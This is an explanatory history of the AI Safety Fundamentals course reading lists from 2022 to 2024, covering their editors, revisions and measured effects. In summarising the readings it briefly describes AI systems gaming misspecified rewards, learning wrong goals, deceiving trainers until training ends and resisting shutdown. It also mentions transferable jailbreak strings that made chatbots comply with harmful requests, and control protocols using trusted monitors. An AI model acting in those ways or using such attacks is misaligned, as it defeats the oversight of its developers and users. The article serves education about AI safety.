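# The AI Safety Fundamentals alignment and governance curricula, 2022 to 2024

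## What were the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, and who wrote their reading lists?

AI Safety Fundamentals was a pair of free, part-time online courses about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. One covered alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their makers intend, and the other covered AI governance, the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. A student group in Cambridge, England, started the alignment course in 2021, and its organisers moved the work to a new nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, in 2022. The courses were called AGI Safety Fundamentals until June 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that humans can do.

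Participants in the courses mostly read other people's work and discussed it. The editors could assign only about four or five texts a week, and they revised the selection for almost every round. The successive lists therefore show what a few well-placed people thought a newcomer should read first. How much they show about the field as a whole depends on who chose the texts, which readers they chose them for, and what was available.

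### A reading group that lost its newcomers

In 2020, the only regular activity in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not come back. The regulars had large gaps in their knowledge and kept explaining the same basic ideas. Learning alone was no easier, since the usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher for a call.

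In November 2020, Dewi Erwan, an organiser at the student group Effective Altruism Cambridge, talked this over with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money.) Ngo offered to put together a structured introduction. Between January and March 2021, he and another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, each took a group of five through the first version. The ten participants led AI safety groups elsewhere and could later teach the course themselves.

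Ngo then revised the list heavily, and the organisers opened the summer 2021 round to anyone online. Erwan expected about 50 applications, but the organisers later reported totals ranging from 230 to 268. They accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, figures Ngo later rounded down to "around 150" and 25.

Ngo mostly chose existing texts instead of writing new ones, partly for lack of time. An earlier online AI safety course, RAISE, had tried to produce its own material and failed, and its founder later singled out this difference between the two courses. An editor who relied on existing texts could assign only what somebody had already written in a teachable form, and BlueDot's founders often found that no paper explained the idea they wanted to teach. A topic's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that the editor thought it unimportant.

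### How a session worked

The organisers grouped participants by how much they already knew about machine learning and AI safety. Groups of four to six met for an hour and a half each week with a facilitator who knew the subject. In the format Ngo set out in late 2022, participants spent around two hours before each meeting on the readings and one exercise. Each weekly block of reading, exercises and discussion is called a session, although the course documents also use "week" and "unit".

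Each session had core readings, which everyone was supposed to finish, and optional ones, which Ngo called "further readings". Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that it was rare for more than 20 participants to open any given optional text, so moving a reading from core to optional nearly amounted to dropping it. A core reading could be much shorter than its title suggests, since Ngo often assigned one section of a long report, or a blog post instead of the paper it was based on.

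After the reading weeks, participants had four weeks to do a project, such as reimplementing a paper, summarising a debate or looking for odd behaviour in a language model. Ngo suggested spending at least ten hours on it.

A few research areas appear in the lists year after year. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It works less well when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of a neural network to work out what it computes. Agent foundations is more abstract. It is mathematical and philosophical research on what an intelligent agent is and how it should reason, mostly independent of current AI systems.

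Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres, or knowledge of who has them, to make and enforce rules on AI. Technical governance covers technical work that supports such rules, for instance testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The versions and their editors

The next round began in January 2022 and had two tracks. The governance track had started the summer before as a short reading list that replaced the last three weeks of the alignment course. The organisers built it into a full curriculum with help from AI governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Dates identify the rounds more reliably than numbers. The organisers called the 2022 round the third at the time, but BlueDot Impact later called it the second, and a short history by BlueDot dates its "first AI safety course" to that year.

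BlueDot Impact dates its founding to August 2022. The founders were Erwan, Will Saunter and Jamie Bernardi, a former machine learning engineer who had been running the courses since 2021. Bernardi (2023) writes in *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for a Cambridge college magazine, that they had a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. The new organisation's first course, on alignment, ran from February to April 2023. Ngo, by then on the governance team at OpenAI, still designed the content. BlueDot Impact aimed the course mainly at people who could go on to technical alignment research. A governance course followed from July to September.

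The name changed from "AGI" to "AI" Safety Fundamentals when that governance course was announced in June 2023, and BlueDot Impact promised a post within a week to explain the change. That same month, *Announcement* (peterhartree, Jamie B and colleagues, 2023) presented audio versions of the readings under the new name. When a commenter asked the reason for the change, Bernardi, the post's "Jamie B", replied on 14 June that a short explanation would come by the end of the week. Searches turn up no such post, but the surviving index of BlueDot Impact's posts goes back only to March 2024, so it doesn't show whether anyone wrote one.

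It seems unlikely that the organisers changed the name to stop advertising AGI. Early critics had feared that the course would inspire people to build AGI, but the founders say this worry lost most of its force once ChatGPT had put AGI in the news, and ChatGPT came out half a year before the name change. The 2023 alignment course also kept a unit called "Artificial General Intelligence".

BlueDot ran no alignment course for the next year, then ran three in 2024, starting in March, June and October. During the gap its staff redesigned the course and took over the editing from Ngo, with Adam Jones doing most of it. Ngo, an alignment researcher, had taken feedback from other AI safety experts, as the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) noted in a guide for local groups. Jones and his colleagues also had participants' ratings of each reading, collected through a new course website. A difference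 between the 2023 and 2024 alignment lists may therefore reflect a change in the field, a new editor's judgement, or participants' finding a text too hard.

BlueDot developed the governance list with outside experts, and it never had a single author of Ngo's standing. Bernardi said that researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research organisation RAND and Cambridge's Machine Learning Group advised on the courses.

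### Did the lists matter?

BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups around the world were using its curricula, without any active encouragement. Universities could use them too. In *AI Governance*, Nie published slides and activities for a 2024 course at Sciences Po in France, designed to accompany the 2023 governance reading list.

The best-known evidence of influence is a study of careers that Erwan published in May 2024. The 2022 alignment course had drawn 450 applications, and the organisers had made 342 offers. Going by CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application forms, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they got their place. In early 2024 it searched for each person online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 who now worked on AI safety roughly full time. (BlueDot gives this as 37 per cent; 123 out of 342 is 36.)

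The rise from 18 to 123 does not measure the course's effect. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. Many of them would presumably have done so anyway, and BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. Over the same two years, ChatGPT appeared and, as BlueDot itself observed, openings in the field multiplied. Isolating the course's effect would require a comparison group. The 108 applicants who were not offered a place could serve as one, though an imperfect one because the organisers presumably preferred stronger candidates, but the study has no figures for them. It also counts people who were offered a place rather than those who attended. Nobody tracked attendance reliably in 2022, so some of the 123 may have done little of the reading.

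BlueDot's estimate of its own effect is much smaller: 20 people. These are the rest of the 105, who had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, either because they planned a different one or because they had no plan. Staff compared those plans with what each person did next and with the survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not otherwise be in the field. (The study's closing paragraphs drop the "most" and credit the course with all 20.)

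That is a judgement about individual lives, made by the organisation that ran the course. It may be too high, since people who apply to spend two months reading about AI safety are already interested in it. It could also be too low, since some of the 85 might have drifted away without the course. Twenty is a reasonable guess, but the true number could be much higher or lower.

Even a firm number would describe the whole course, including its discussions, facilitators and contacts, not just the readings. Participants did value the readings. Jones reported that when BlueDot asked its March 2024 participants what had been most valuable, 63 per cent of responses mentioned the resources and exercises and 50 per cent mentioned the group discussions.

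### Which versions survive

The earliest full list that survives from these years is an archived Google document maintained by Ngo. It is undated, but it must be from between October 2022 and early January 2023, because it includes a paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton from that October and a call for applications, due by 5 January, for the February 2023 cohort. The people in the career study, who started in January 2022, must have read an earlier version.

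The main record of the later courses is a set of web pages, which BlueDot Impact moved to its own site when it closed the separate AI Safety Fundamentals site. Each page shows a course as it was last edited, which may not be how participants saw it. For example, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023) opens with advice to take the 2024 course instead, so someone edited it after the 2023 course had ended. Independent notes help show what participants saw. Reynolds, who was a participant in 2021 and a paid facilitator in the following two years, wrote up both 2023 courses, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* and *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. The latter lists governance readings session by session.

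The 2024 lists are harder to establish because BlueDot Impact kept changing them from week to week while a course was running. The preserved 2024 alignment page includes a session on robustness, unlearning and control that first appeared in June, so it does not represent the March course. BlueDot Impact's session plans do cover the March course, and they go straight from scalable oversight to mechanistic interpretability. The governance page, BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025), is even less useful because it dates from an April 2025 update.

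| Version | Who chose the readings | Main surviving record |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, late 2022 | Ngo | Archived document, datable to within about three months |
| Alignment, February–April 2023 | Ngo | Web page as last edited; Reynolds's summary |
| Governance, July–September 2023 | BlueDot with outside experts | Web page as last edited; Reynolds's list |
| Alignment, March 2024 | Jones and colleagues | Session plans |
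| Alignment, June and October 2024 | Jones and colleagues | Web page as last edited |
| Governance, 2024 | BlueDot with outside experts | Web page updated in April 2025 |

Course participants did projects in the summer of 2021, and Ngo's late-2022 document has two pages of project instructions. But in mid-2024 BlueDot Impact described the early 2023 alignment course as the first in which it had tried projects, so its recollections need checking against these documents.

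## What did the alignment course ask people to read in 2022 and 2023?

In late 2022, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* described the first half of the course as the motivations and arguments behind the field and the second half as proposals for technical solutions. Sessions 1 to 3 presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, sessions 4 to 6 were on possible technical remedies, and session 7 briefly covered agent foundations, governance and careers. Beginners could add an introductory session on machine learning.

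### The case for worrying

The readings for session 1 argued that AGI is plausible and that its makers may not understand it. In *Four Background Claims*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that humans have a general ability to solve problems and that machines could exceed it. Ngo defined AGI more carefully in two sections of his *AGI Safety from First Principles*. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI pioneer Rich Sutton observed that general methods using a lot of computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Ngo inferred that people might build an AGI while knowing very little about how it thinks. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, wrote that larger systems often show new behaviours that nobody predicted.

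The last reading of that session was Holden Karnofsky's summary of the "biological anchors" report. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train a neural network as large as a human brain and concludes that this will probably be feasible within about four decades. Ngo called the estimate highly uncertain and advised groups not to dwell on it, since most of the course did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

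Session 2 was about goals. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *Reward misspecification* means that the rewards favour something the designers did not want. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected examples, including a boat in a racing game that circled, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race.

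In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns the wrong goal even though the rewards are right. Rewards shape a system during training, but the system does not use them when it acts, so it may have learned a different goal that earned the same rewards. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still had the skill to avoid obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level because it had learned the wrong goal.

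Neither problem is obviously catastrophic. The argument that they could lead to catastrophe relied on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. The assigned chapter of *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists these as preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving its technology and gaining resources. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore resist being switched off. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) combined these ideas into a three-phase story in which a system first exploits misspecified rewards, then learns to deceive its trainers, and finally carries the wrong goals into new situations.

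Session 3 covered how AI could cause a disaster. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves and progress suddenly speeds up. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, described two scenarios that do not require one. In the first, AI systems pursue measurable targets so effectively that people gradually lose control over the things that are hard to measure. In the second, AI systems that seek influence behave well until nobody can stop them. Because Ngo assigned both texts, a participant could reject the intelligence explosion and still be convinced that AI could cause a disaster.

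Steinhardt used a thought experiment about deceptive alignment to explain why someone might deploy such a system. A system that has acquired its own goal and understands that it is in training has a reason to behave well until training ends. Most of the session also consisted of thought experiments.

### The techniques

Session 4 covered ways of learning from people. The simplest is imitation, which gives a system little incentive to misbehave but makes it hard for it to do better than the humans it copies. RLHF can reward good solutions that no human would have thought of, but Ngo pointed out that it also rewards manipulation whenever manipulation earns a high rating. Participants read blog posts on two RLHF projects, on a model that wrote critiques to help people notice flaws, and on a model that searched for prompts that made another model misbehave. They then read the full paper behind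 one of the four. In a short post, Christiano explained that it is hard to infer what people want from what they do, because people make mistakes and an observer has to tell the mistakes from the preferences.

Session 5 covered tasks that people cannot judge without help. Christiano's *iterated amplification* starts with a weak model and a person who can break a hard question into easier ones. The person gives the parts to copies of the model and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with that stronger model. The method works only if hard tasks divide into parts that someone can check.

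In *debate*, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human picks the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could not have answered the question could still reach the truth. Beth Barnes and Christiano had tried debate with human debaters and found a weakness they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing an error that the honest debater knows is there but cannot find. Ngo made their report a core reading, so participants studied the proposal and a serious objection to it in the same week.

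According to Ngo, the session 5 methods had weaker experimental support than those of session 4, but there were better reasons to expect them to work on AGI. "Unfortunately", Ngo wrote, "we don't yet have techniques with both of these properties".

Session 6 was about interpretability. Its readings showed how to visualize what a single neuron responds to, how neurons combine into "circuits" that detect more complex things, and how to find and edit a fact stored in a language model. The final reading described a search for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system.

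### Was the early course purely theoretical?

A count of the late-2022 core readings contradicts that impression, though the first three sessions could easily give it. A reading counts as experimental here if the work behind it reports results that its authors got by training a neural network or examining a trained one, even if participants read only a blog post or an extract. The count excludes the optional introductory session and treats a choice of one text from three as a single reading.

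By this rule, 12 of the 35 core readings were experimental:

- **Sessions 1 to 3:** one of 14, the study by Langosco and colleagues.
- **Sessions 4 to 6:** 11 of 16. These were the four blog posts in session 4, the papers on book summaries, iterated amplification and debate in session 5, and everything in session 6 except a short conceptual essay by Chris Olah.
- **Session 7:** none of five.

Two of the twelve readings counted as experimental are borderline. The debate paper is mainly a theoretical proposal with a small test on images of digits, and participants read only the opening part of the AlphaZero paper. The count excludes Krakovna's collection because its examples came from other people's experiments. Depending on how these three are classified, between 10 and 13 readings were experimental, or roughly a third of the list.

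That share had grown during the year. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) outlined the round that began in January 2022. By the same rule, 6 of the outline's 28 core readings were experimental, counting its material on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a person's goals from their behaviour) as one non-experimental reading. Over the following months, Ngo added seven experimental readings and made one optional. He dated five of the seven to 2022, so much of the change probably reflects newly published research.

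Some changes replaced arguments with experiments. In January, participants learned about goal misgeneralisation from a theoretical paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who called it the inner alignment problem. By late 2022, they read about Langosco's experiments instead. Interpretability, which had shared a session with MIRI's mathematical research, got its own.

Readers influenced the list too. One commenter on the January outline, who had taken the first round of the course, complained that every reading on goals now assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed that this was an important question, but said that a satisfactory text was hard to find. He then swapped in part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. By the end of the year that report was optional again, and Ngo's own 2022 paper was a core reading.

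The undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, another group's adaptation of the Cambridge syllabus, may preserve parts of an even older version. It requires *Will Humans Build Goal-Directed Agents?*, which the commenter remembered as a core reading from the first round, so the group probably worked from a 2021 list. It is impossible to tell which of the other readings Ngo chose.

### Alignment 201, the advanced sequel

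In October 2022 Ngo published a second curriculum, *Alignment 201 curriculum*, for people who wanted to follow current research discussions. He assumed that readers had finished the first course and had also taken courses on deep learning and reinforcement learning. These were minimum prerequisites, and he thought most people who intended to work on alignment should get considerably more engineering or research experience before reading the whole curriculum. He designed it for independent study at first, with a small pilot to follow.

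The introductory course presented a fairly unified case, whereas the sequel began with disagreements between people who accepted it. BlueDot Impact's *Further Understanding the Alignment Problem*, the page for its opening session, pairs *AGI Ruin* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, with a reply by Christiano. Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a failure with a powerful enough AI would kill everyone. Christiano accepts that the danger is serious but expects researchers to learn a good deal from weaker systems, and to get help from them. (Both essays were optional in the introductory course.)

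The other two core readings of that session are about how to research systems that do not exist yet. One makes the case for worst-case thinking, which means looking for methods that would work even if an AI turned out as badly as it plausibly could. The other, by Steinhardt, is more hopeful about experiments. According to a summary in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* podcast, he argues that findings often hold for much larger models, even when those models show new kinds of behaviour. If he is right, a newcomer can gather useful evidence about AGI by experimenting on today's models, though the results could be falsely reassuring if he is wrong.

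Later sessions went further into task decomposition, misgeneralisation and interpretability. Readers then chose one of three tracks: agent foundations, the science of deep learning, or eliciting latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people have no way to check. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that the usual approach is some version of asking the model, but its answer may not match what it knows. BlueDot Impact's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists the original report and two pages about a competition for solutions, so readers of this track were studying a problem that was still unsolved.

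Ngo warned readers not to assume that researchers agreed on the value of any of these directions. A commenter on the announcement asked why a course about aligning AI with human values ignored decades of research on what those values are. Ngo replied that most people in the field expected the hardest part to be robustly aligning an AI with any goal at all. On this view, an AGI would understand human values well enough, and the difficulty would be getting it to act on them. The commenter was not persuaded, and thought that aligning an AI with one person's goal was perhaps 2 per cent of the way to aligning it with everyone's. Both curricula reflected Ngo's view and had almost nothing on psychology or ethics.

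### What changed in 2023

The version that ran from February 2023 kept most of the ideas but rearranged them.

| Session | January 2022 | Late 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Threat models and types of solutions | Goal misgeneralisation |
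| 4 | Learning from humans | Learning from humans | Task decomposition for scalable oversight |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight |
| 6 | Other paradigms for safety work | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| 7 | AI governance | Agent foundations, AI governance and careers | Governance or agent foundations |

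Session 1 gained readings on the kind of AI then in the news. BlueDot Impact's *Artificial General Intelligence* includes a report on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and a talk on why and how companies scale up language models. *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's five-minute essay, became optional, probably because the new talk covered similar material with current examples.

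The course dropped its session on threat models and moved the readings to the sessions on the ideas they illustrated. Muehlhauser and Salamon's reading went into session 1, and Christiano's scenarios into sessions 2 and 3. RLHF also came earlier. BlueDot Impact's *Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence* presents it as an attempt to fix misspecified rewards, right after the examples of the problem. This blurred the old division between a half on motivations and a half on solutions, but participants no longer had to wait two weeks to hear about attempted solutions.

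Goal misgeneralisation now had its own session, having previously shared one with two other big ideas. BlueDot Impact's *Goal misgeneralisation* makes the Langosco paper optional and replaces it with a blog post and paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind. Participants still read about experiments, so the change looks like a choice between two explanations of the same idea.

Scalable oversight grew from one session to two. BlueDot Impact's *Task decomposition for scalable oversight* opens the topic with a paper by Samuel Bowman and colleagues on how to study the problem before AI surpasses experts. They choose a task that a model does better than laypeople but worse than specialists. The laypeople try to get good answers with the model's help, and the specialists can check the results. Reynolds notes that in a first trial, people working with an unreliable chatbot did better than the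 chatbot alone or people alone.

The same session also included two papers on prompting methods meant to improve language models' reasoning. One method, least-to-most prompting, has the model split a problem into parts and solve them in order. On one test, a GPT-3 model's accuracy was 16.2 per cent when it was simply asked for step-by-step reasoning and 99.7 per cent with least-to-most prompting. BlueDot Impact included the paper because answers in smaller steps might be easier to supervise.

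Debate stayed in session 5, now alongside methods that search for inputs on which a model misbehaves so that developers can train it not to. BlueDot Impact's *Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight* explains that debate relies on the strong assumption that true arguments are more persuasive, and the search methods on the strong assumption that they can produce realistic inputs. But the report on obfuscated arguments became optional, so most participants would have learned debate's main assumption without reading the best-known evidence against it.

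The course's interpretability material became more technical. BlueDot Impact's *Interpretability* adds work on superposition, a network's ability to store more features than it has dimensions, which helps explain why one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. It also adds linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a network's internal activity contains a given piece of information.

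Not everybody had to read the harder texts, and by 2023 two people could finish the same course having read noticeably different things. In its call for applicants, *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, BlueDot Impact said it expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from outside its main audience of engineers and technical students. Reynolds marks several readings, including the one on superposition, as "Advanced ML". Advanced groups got a mathematical paper by Alex Turner and colleagues on when optimal behaviour involves seeking power, while the standard text was still Bostrom's chapter. Groups could also choose their last topic. Governance was the default for session 7, but Reynolds's group picked agent foundations.

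## What did the 2024 revisions add to and drop from the alignment course, and why?

The alignment course that opened in March 2024 spent one session on why AI might be dangerous, down from most of three in the 2023 version. According to BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, session 1 covered current AI and where it might lead, and session 2 covered the alignment problem. The next four covered RLHF, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and technical governance, and session 7 covered how to contribute. The readings described here come from the course pages as last edited.

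### More room for techniques

In the 2024 outline, BlueDot Impact gave RLHF its own session under the question "Why do AI systems today mostly do what we want?" The 2023 course had presented RLHF as an attempt to fix badly specified rewards. The new question was a natural starting point for readers who already used chatbots trained with RLHF.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* lists four core readings for that session. One is a video about an accident at OpenAI, where a coding error reversed the reward used to train the language model GPT-2. The model learned to write the obscene text that its human raters liked least. The others are an illustrated explainer, a survey of RLHF's open problems, and the AI company Anthropic's paper on "constitutional AI". In that method a model criticises and compares answers using a written list of principles, so people have to rate fewer of them.

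The course cut scalable oversight from two sessions to one. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* keeps the original papers on iterated amplification and debate, and adds an OpenAI experiment on "weak-to-strong generalization". OpenAI trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves, and the strong model often did better than the weaker one. The report on obfuscated arguments no longer appears, even in the optional readings.

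The 2024 course treated interpretability more critically. The core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* include a long list of ways interpretability might reduce risk and an essay that argues against almost all of them. A participant could reasonably finish that session doubting whether the research was worth doing.

The 2024 course was more about techniques, but participants read fewer experimental papers about them. In late 2022, 11 of the 16 core readings on techniques were experimental, by the rule used earlier for the 2022 list. In the 2024 sessions on RLHF, oversight, robustness and interpretability, 8 of 18 were experimental, or 10 if two popular accounts of other people's experiments count. Introductions and essays had replaced some of the papers.

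### What happened to the classic texts

Most of the older arguments stayed on the course pages as optional readings, which few participants opened.

| Reading | Late 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Four Background Claims* (Soares) | Core | Core | Core |
| *AGI Safety from First Principles* (Ngo) | Core | Core | Optional |
| Examples of reward misspecification (Krakovna and colleagues) | Core | Core | Optional |
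| Chapter on instrumental convergence (Bostrom) | Core | Core for standard groups | Optional |
| Two scenarios without an intelligence explosion (Christiano) | Core | Core | Optional |
| Goal misgeneralisation (Shah and colleagues) | Optional | Core | Optional |
| *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton) | Core | Optional | Optional |
| Debate proposal (Irving and colleagues) | Core | Core | Core |
| Obfuscated arguments (Barnes and Christiano) | Core | Optional | Not listed |

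BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, the page for the session on the alignment problem, has seven core readings and twenty optional ones. *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, was optional in late 2022 and core by 2024.

BlueDot doesn't explain these moves individually in its retrospectives, but teaching considerations seem to have strongly influenced them. In the late-2022 document, Ngo described Cotra's article as tying together the ideas of that week's core readings "in a more accessible way". An editor with limited reading time to fill could assign Cotra's article and make the originals optional.

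BlueDot's staff also began writing their own introductions, such as *What is AI alignment?* and *What risks does AI pose?* Jones said they wrote one on scalable oversight because they thought there was no good alternative. Participants particularly liked that piece, which quickly introduced them to many unfamiliar concepts.

Ratings also influenced the revisions. Jones listed the four least-liked resources of the March course, which scored between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5. One was advice on getting feedback, used in the project phase. The other three were an article about the chipmaker Nvidia, a paper on trends in computing power and an explainer on mechanistic interpretability. All three are optional on the preserved pages, and a newer introduction to mechanistic interpretability is core. The old explainer's low rating is enough to explain why BlueDot replaced it, without a theory about the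 field's priorities.

The course sometimes kept teaching an idea after it stopped requiring the text that had introduced it. In the March course, the papers on "outer" misalignment (reward misspecification) and "inner" misalignment (goal misgeneralisation) were optional, but participants still practised telling the two apart. Before session 2, each participant researched a real case of misalignment. In the session they taught it to a partner, who then had to explain to the group whether the problem was outer or inner.

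### The June changes

For the June round, BlueDot Impact made two changes to the sessions and explained both. The first was to drop "week 0", an introduction to machine learning that participants studied on their own in the same week as their icebreaker meeting, because people kept confusing it with the icebreaker. Staff moved the essential material into session 1, made some of the rest optional, and moved part of session 1 into session 2 to even out the workload. The core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* include two videos on how neural networks work and learn, which Ngo had used in the optional introductory session of 2022.

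The second change was a new session on robustness, unlearning and control. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving well when somebody designs inputs to make it misbehave. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge or abilities from a trained model. AI control means designing safeguards that should work even if the AI tries to get around them.

BlueDot gave several reasons. Control had been in the technical governance session, where it was a little out of place and took up room. Robustness and unlearning were active research areas that participants had asked about, and BlueDot considered them important for preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Another reason was administrative, since most of BlueDot's courses had eight sessions and this one had seven.

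Part of *Unit 5* in BlueDot Impact's 2023 course was about robustness, but the March 2024 redesign cut the topic. BlueDot called robustness "missing from the course", and the June revision partly restored it with newer readings.

The 2024 session's page, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, includes a 2023 paper on attacks that work across many chatbots. It describes strings of text that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. Strings developed on openly available models often worked on commercial ones too. The paper on control tests ways of using an untrusted model to write code, for example by having a weaker, trusted model check the work and pass suspicious cases to a person.

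Participants in the June round saw control as the least relevant part of the session. BlueDot considered dropping it because later sessions did not build on it, good readings were scarce and people could easily pick it up later. None of these reasons concerned whether control works. The control paper is still a core reading on the preserved page.

### The disappearance of agent foundations

Agent foundations is the clearest example of a whole research area that the course dropped. In late 2022 it took up only part of session 7, and its core readings took under half an hour. Everyone read the first part of *Embedded Agents*, on the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Much standard theory instead treats the agent as outside its environment, like someone playing a video game.

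Participants then chose one of three blog posts. The first was about how an ideal reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. The second proposed a replacement for the standard mathematical framework for causation, and the third used diagrams to work out what an AI has an incentive to influence. Ngo added a warning that people disagreed about how relevant this research was to deep learning.

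In 2023 the topic grew into a full session, with seven core readings and an hour and forty minutes of reading, but only for groups that chose it over governance. The page, BlueDot Impact's *Resources*, starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that in effect simulates every possible sequence of actions in every possible environment. No computer could run AIXI, and the page uses it to show the limits of theories that separate an agent from its world. The page also includes a text by Yudkowsky on logical decision theory, which accounts for correlations between the decisions of different agents. For instance, two copies of the same program can expect to make the same choice. Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation between AI systems moved here from the governance readings.

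By March 2024 the course had dropped the session, leaving only a short passage in *What we didn't cover in this course*, a BlueDot Impact article that later became a core reading in *Unit 8*, on contributing to AI safety. BlueDot Impact wrote that most of the course had explored "fairly empirical research agendas" aimed at today's kinds of AI, namely neural networks trained by gradient descent. It added that future systems might use different technology and that the field had no agreed definition of alignment. It described agent foundations as "in some ways" the basic science of alignment.

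This is a generous description of work the editors had just cut. The article's only stated reason for the omissions is that an eight-week, part-time course can't cover everything. Besides theory, the omitted topics include work on "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately create deceptive AI systems to study them; interpretability research that follows how a network's structure changes during training; and imitation learning, although Ngo had made a lecture on it a core reading in 2022.

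A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by one of BlueDot's founders, was tempted to create a course on conceptual alignment, especially now that BlueDot had removed agent foundations. But in a footnote, the commenter called the removal "quite a reasonable decision", thinking that slow theoretical work was less pressing if AGI was coming sooner and that many beginners would wonder why they were being taught it. BlueDot's co-founder replied with practical advice, such as interviewing three to five experts before drafting a curriculum, and neither defended nor regretted the removal.

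MIRI, the institute most associated with agent foundations, was changing direction at about the same time. In January 2024 it published a new strategy, which stated that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI would keep supporting some technical research, but its top priority was now public communication and policy change. It had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

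BlueDot never cited MIRI's decision as a reason for dropping agent foundations, and its redesign was probably well under way by January. BlueDot was also sending newcomers towards experimental alignment research, whereas MIRI had lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, by theory or by experiment. A simpler explanation is that agent foundations was hard to teach in a week and had already been optional for a year.

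### Did the new version work?

Participants liked the course. In March, the average rating for a core resource was 4.35 out of 5, from 6,118 ratings, and 91 per cent of core resources averaged above 4. Videos were rated slightly higher than texts. Very low ratings were rare, and most came in roughly equal numbers from people who found a reading too easy and people who found it too hard. Jones took this as a sign that the level was about right and that the course didn't need to be split by technical skill.

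A larger share of participants also finished the course. BlueDot estimates that 44 per cent attended the last reading session in 2023, compared with 74 per cent in March 2024 and 67 per cent in June. (The June retrospective gives 71 per cent for March.) The share who submitted a project rose from 17 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent in March and 50 per cent in June. Judges rated 56 per cent of the June projects as high-quality, up from 42 per cent.

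These figures are weak evidence about the reading list. Between March and June, BlueDot also stopped moving people into new groups for the project phase, supplied templates for proposals and write-ups, and published examples of good projects. It tentatively credited these changes for the improvement. The main change to the readings, a new session, may even have hurt attendance because it made the course a week longer. Ratings show whether people found a text clear and useful, but beginners can't judge whether an editor left out something more important.

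According to *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024), session 2 was the only session whose resources did not have an average rating above 4. Some facilitators said the course might not be clear enough about its focus on catastrophic risks. BlueDot Impact agreed and called this "a failure of session 2 in particular". It found that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of such risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety the organisers thought they should work on. Staff had tried to correct this by steering participants' projects, but concluded that this hadn't been enough.

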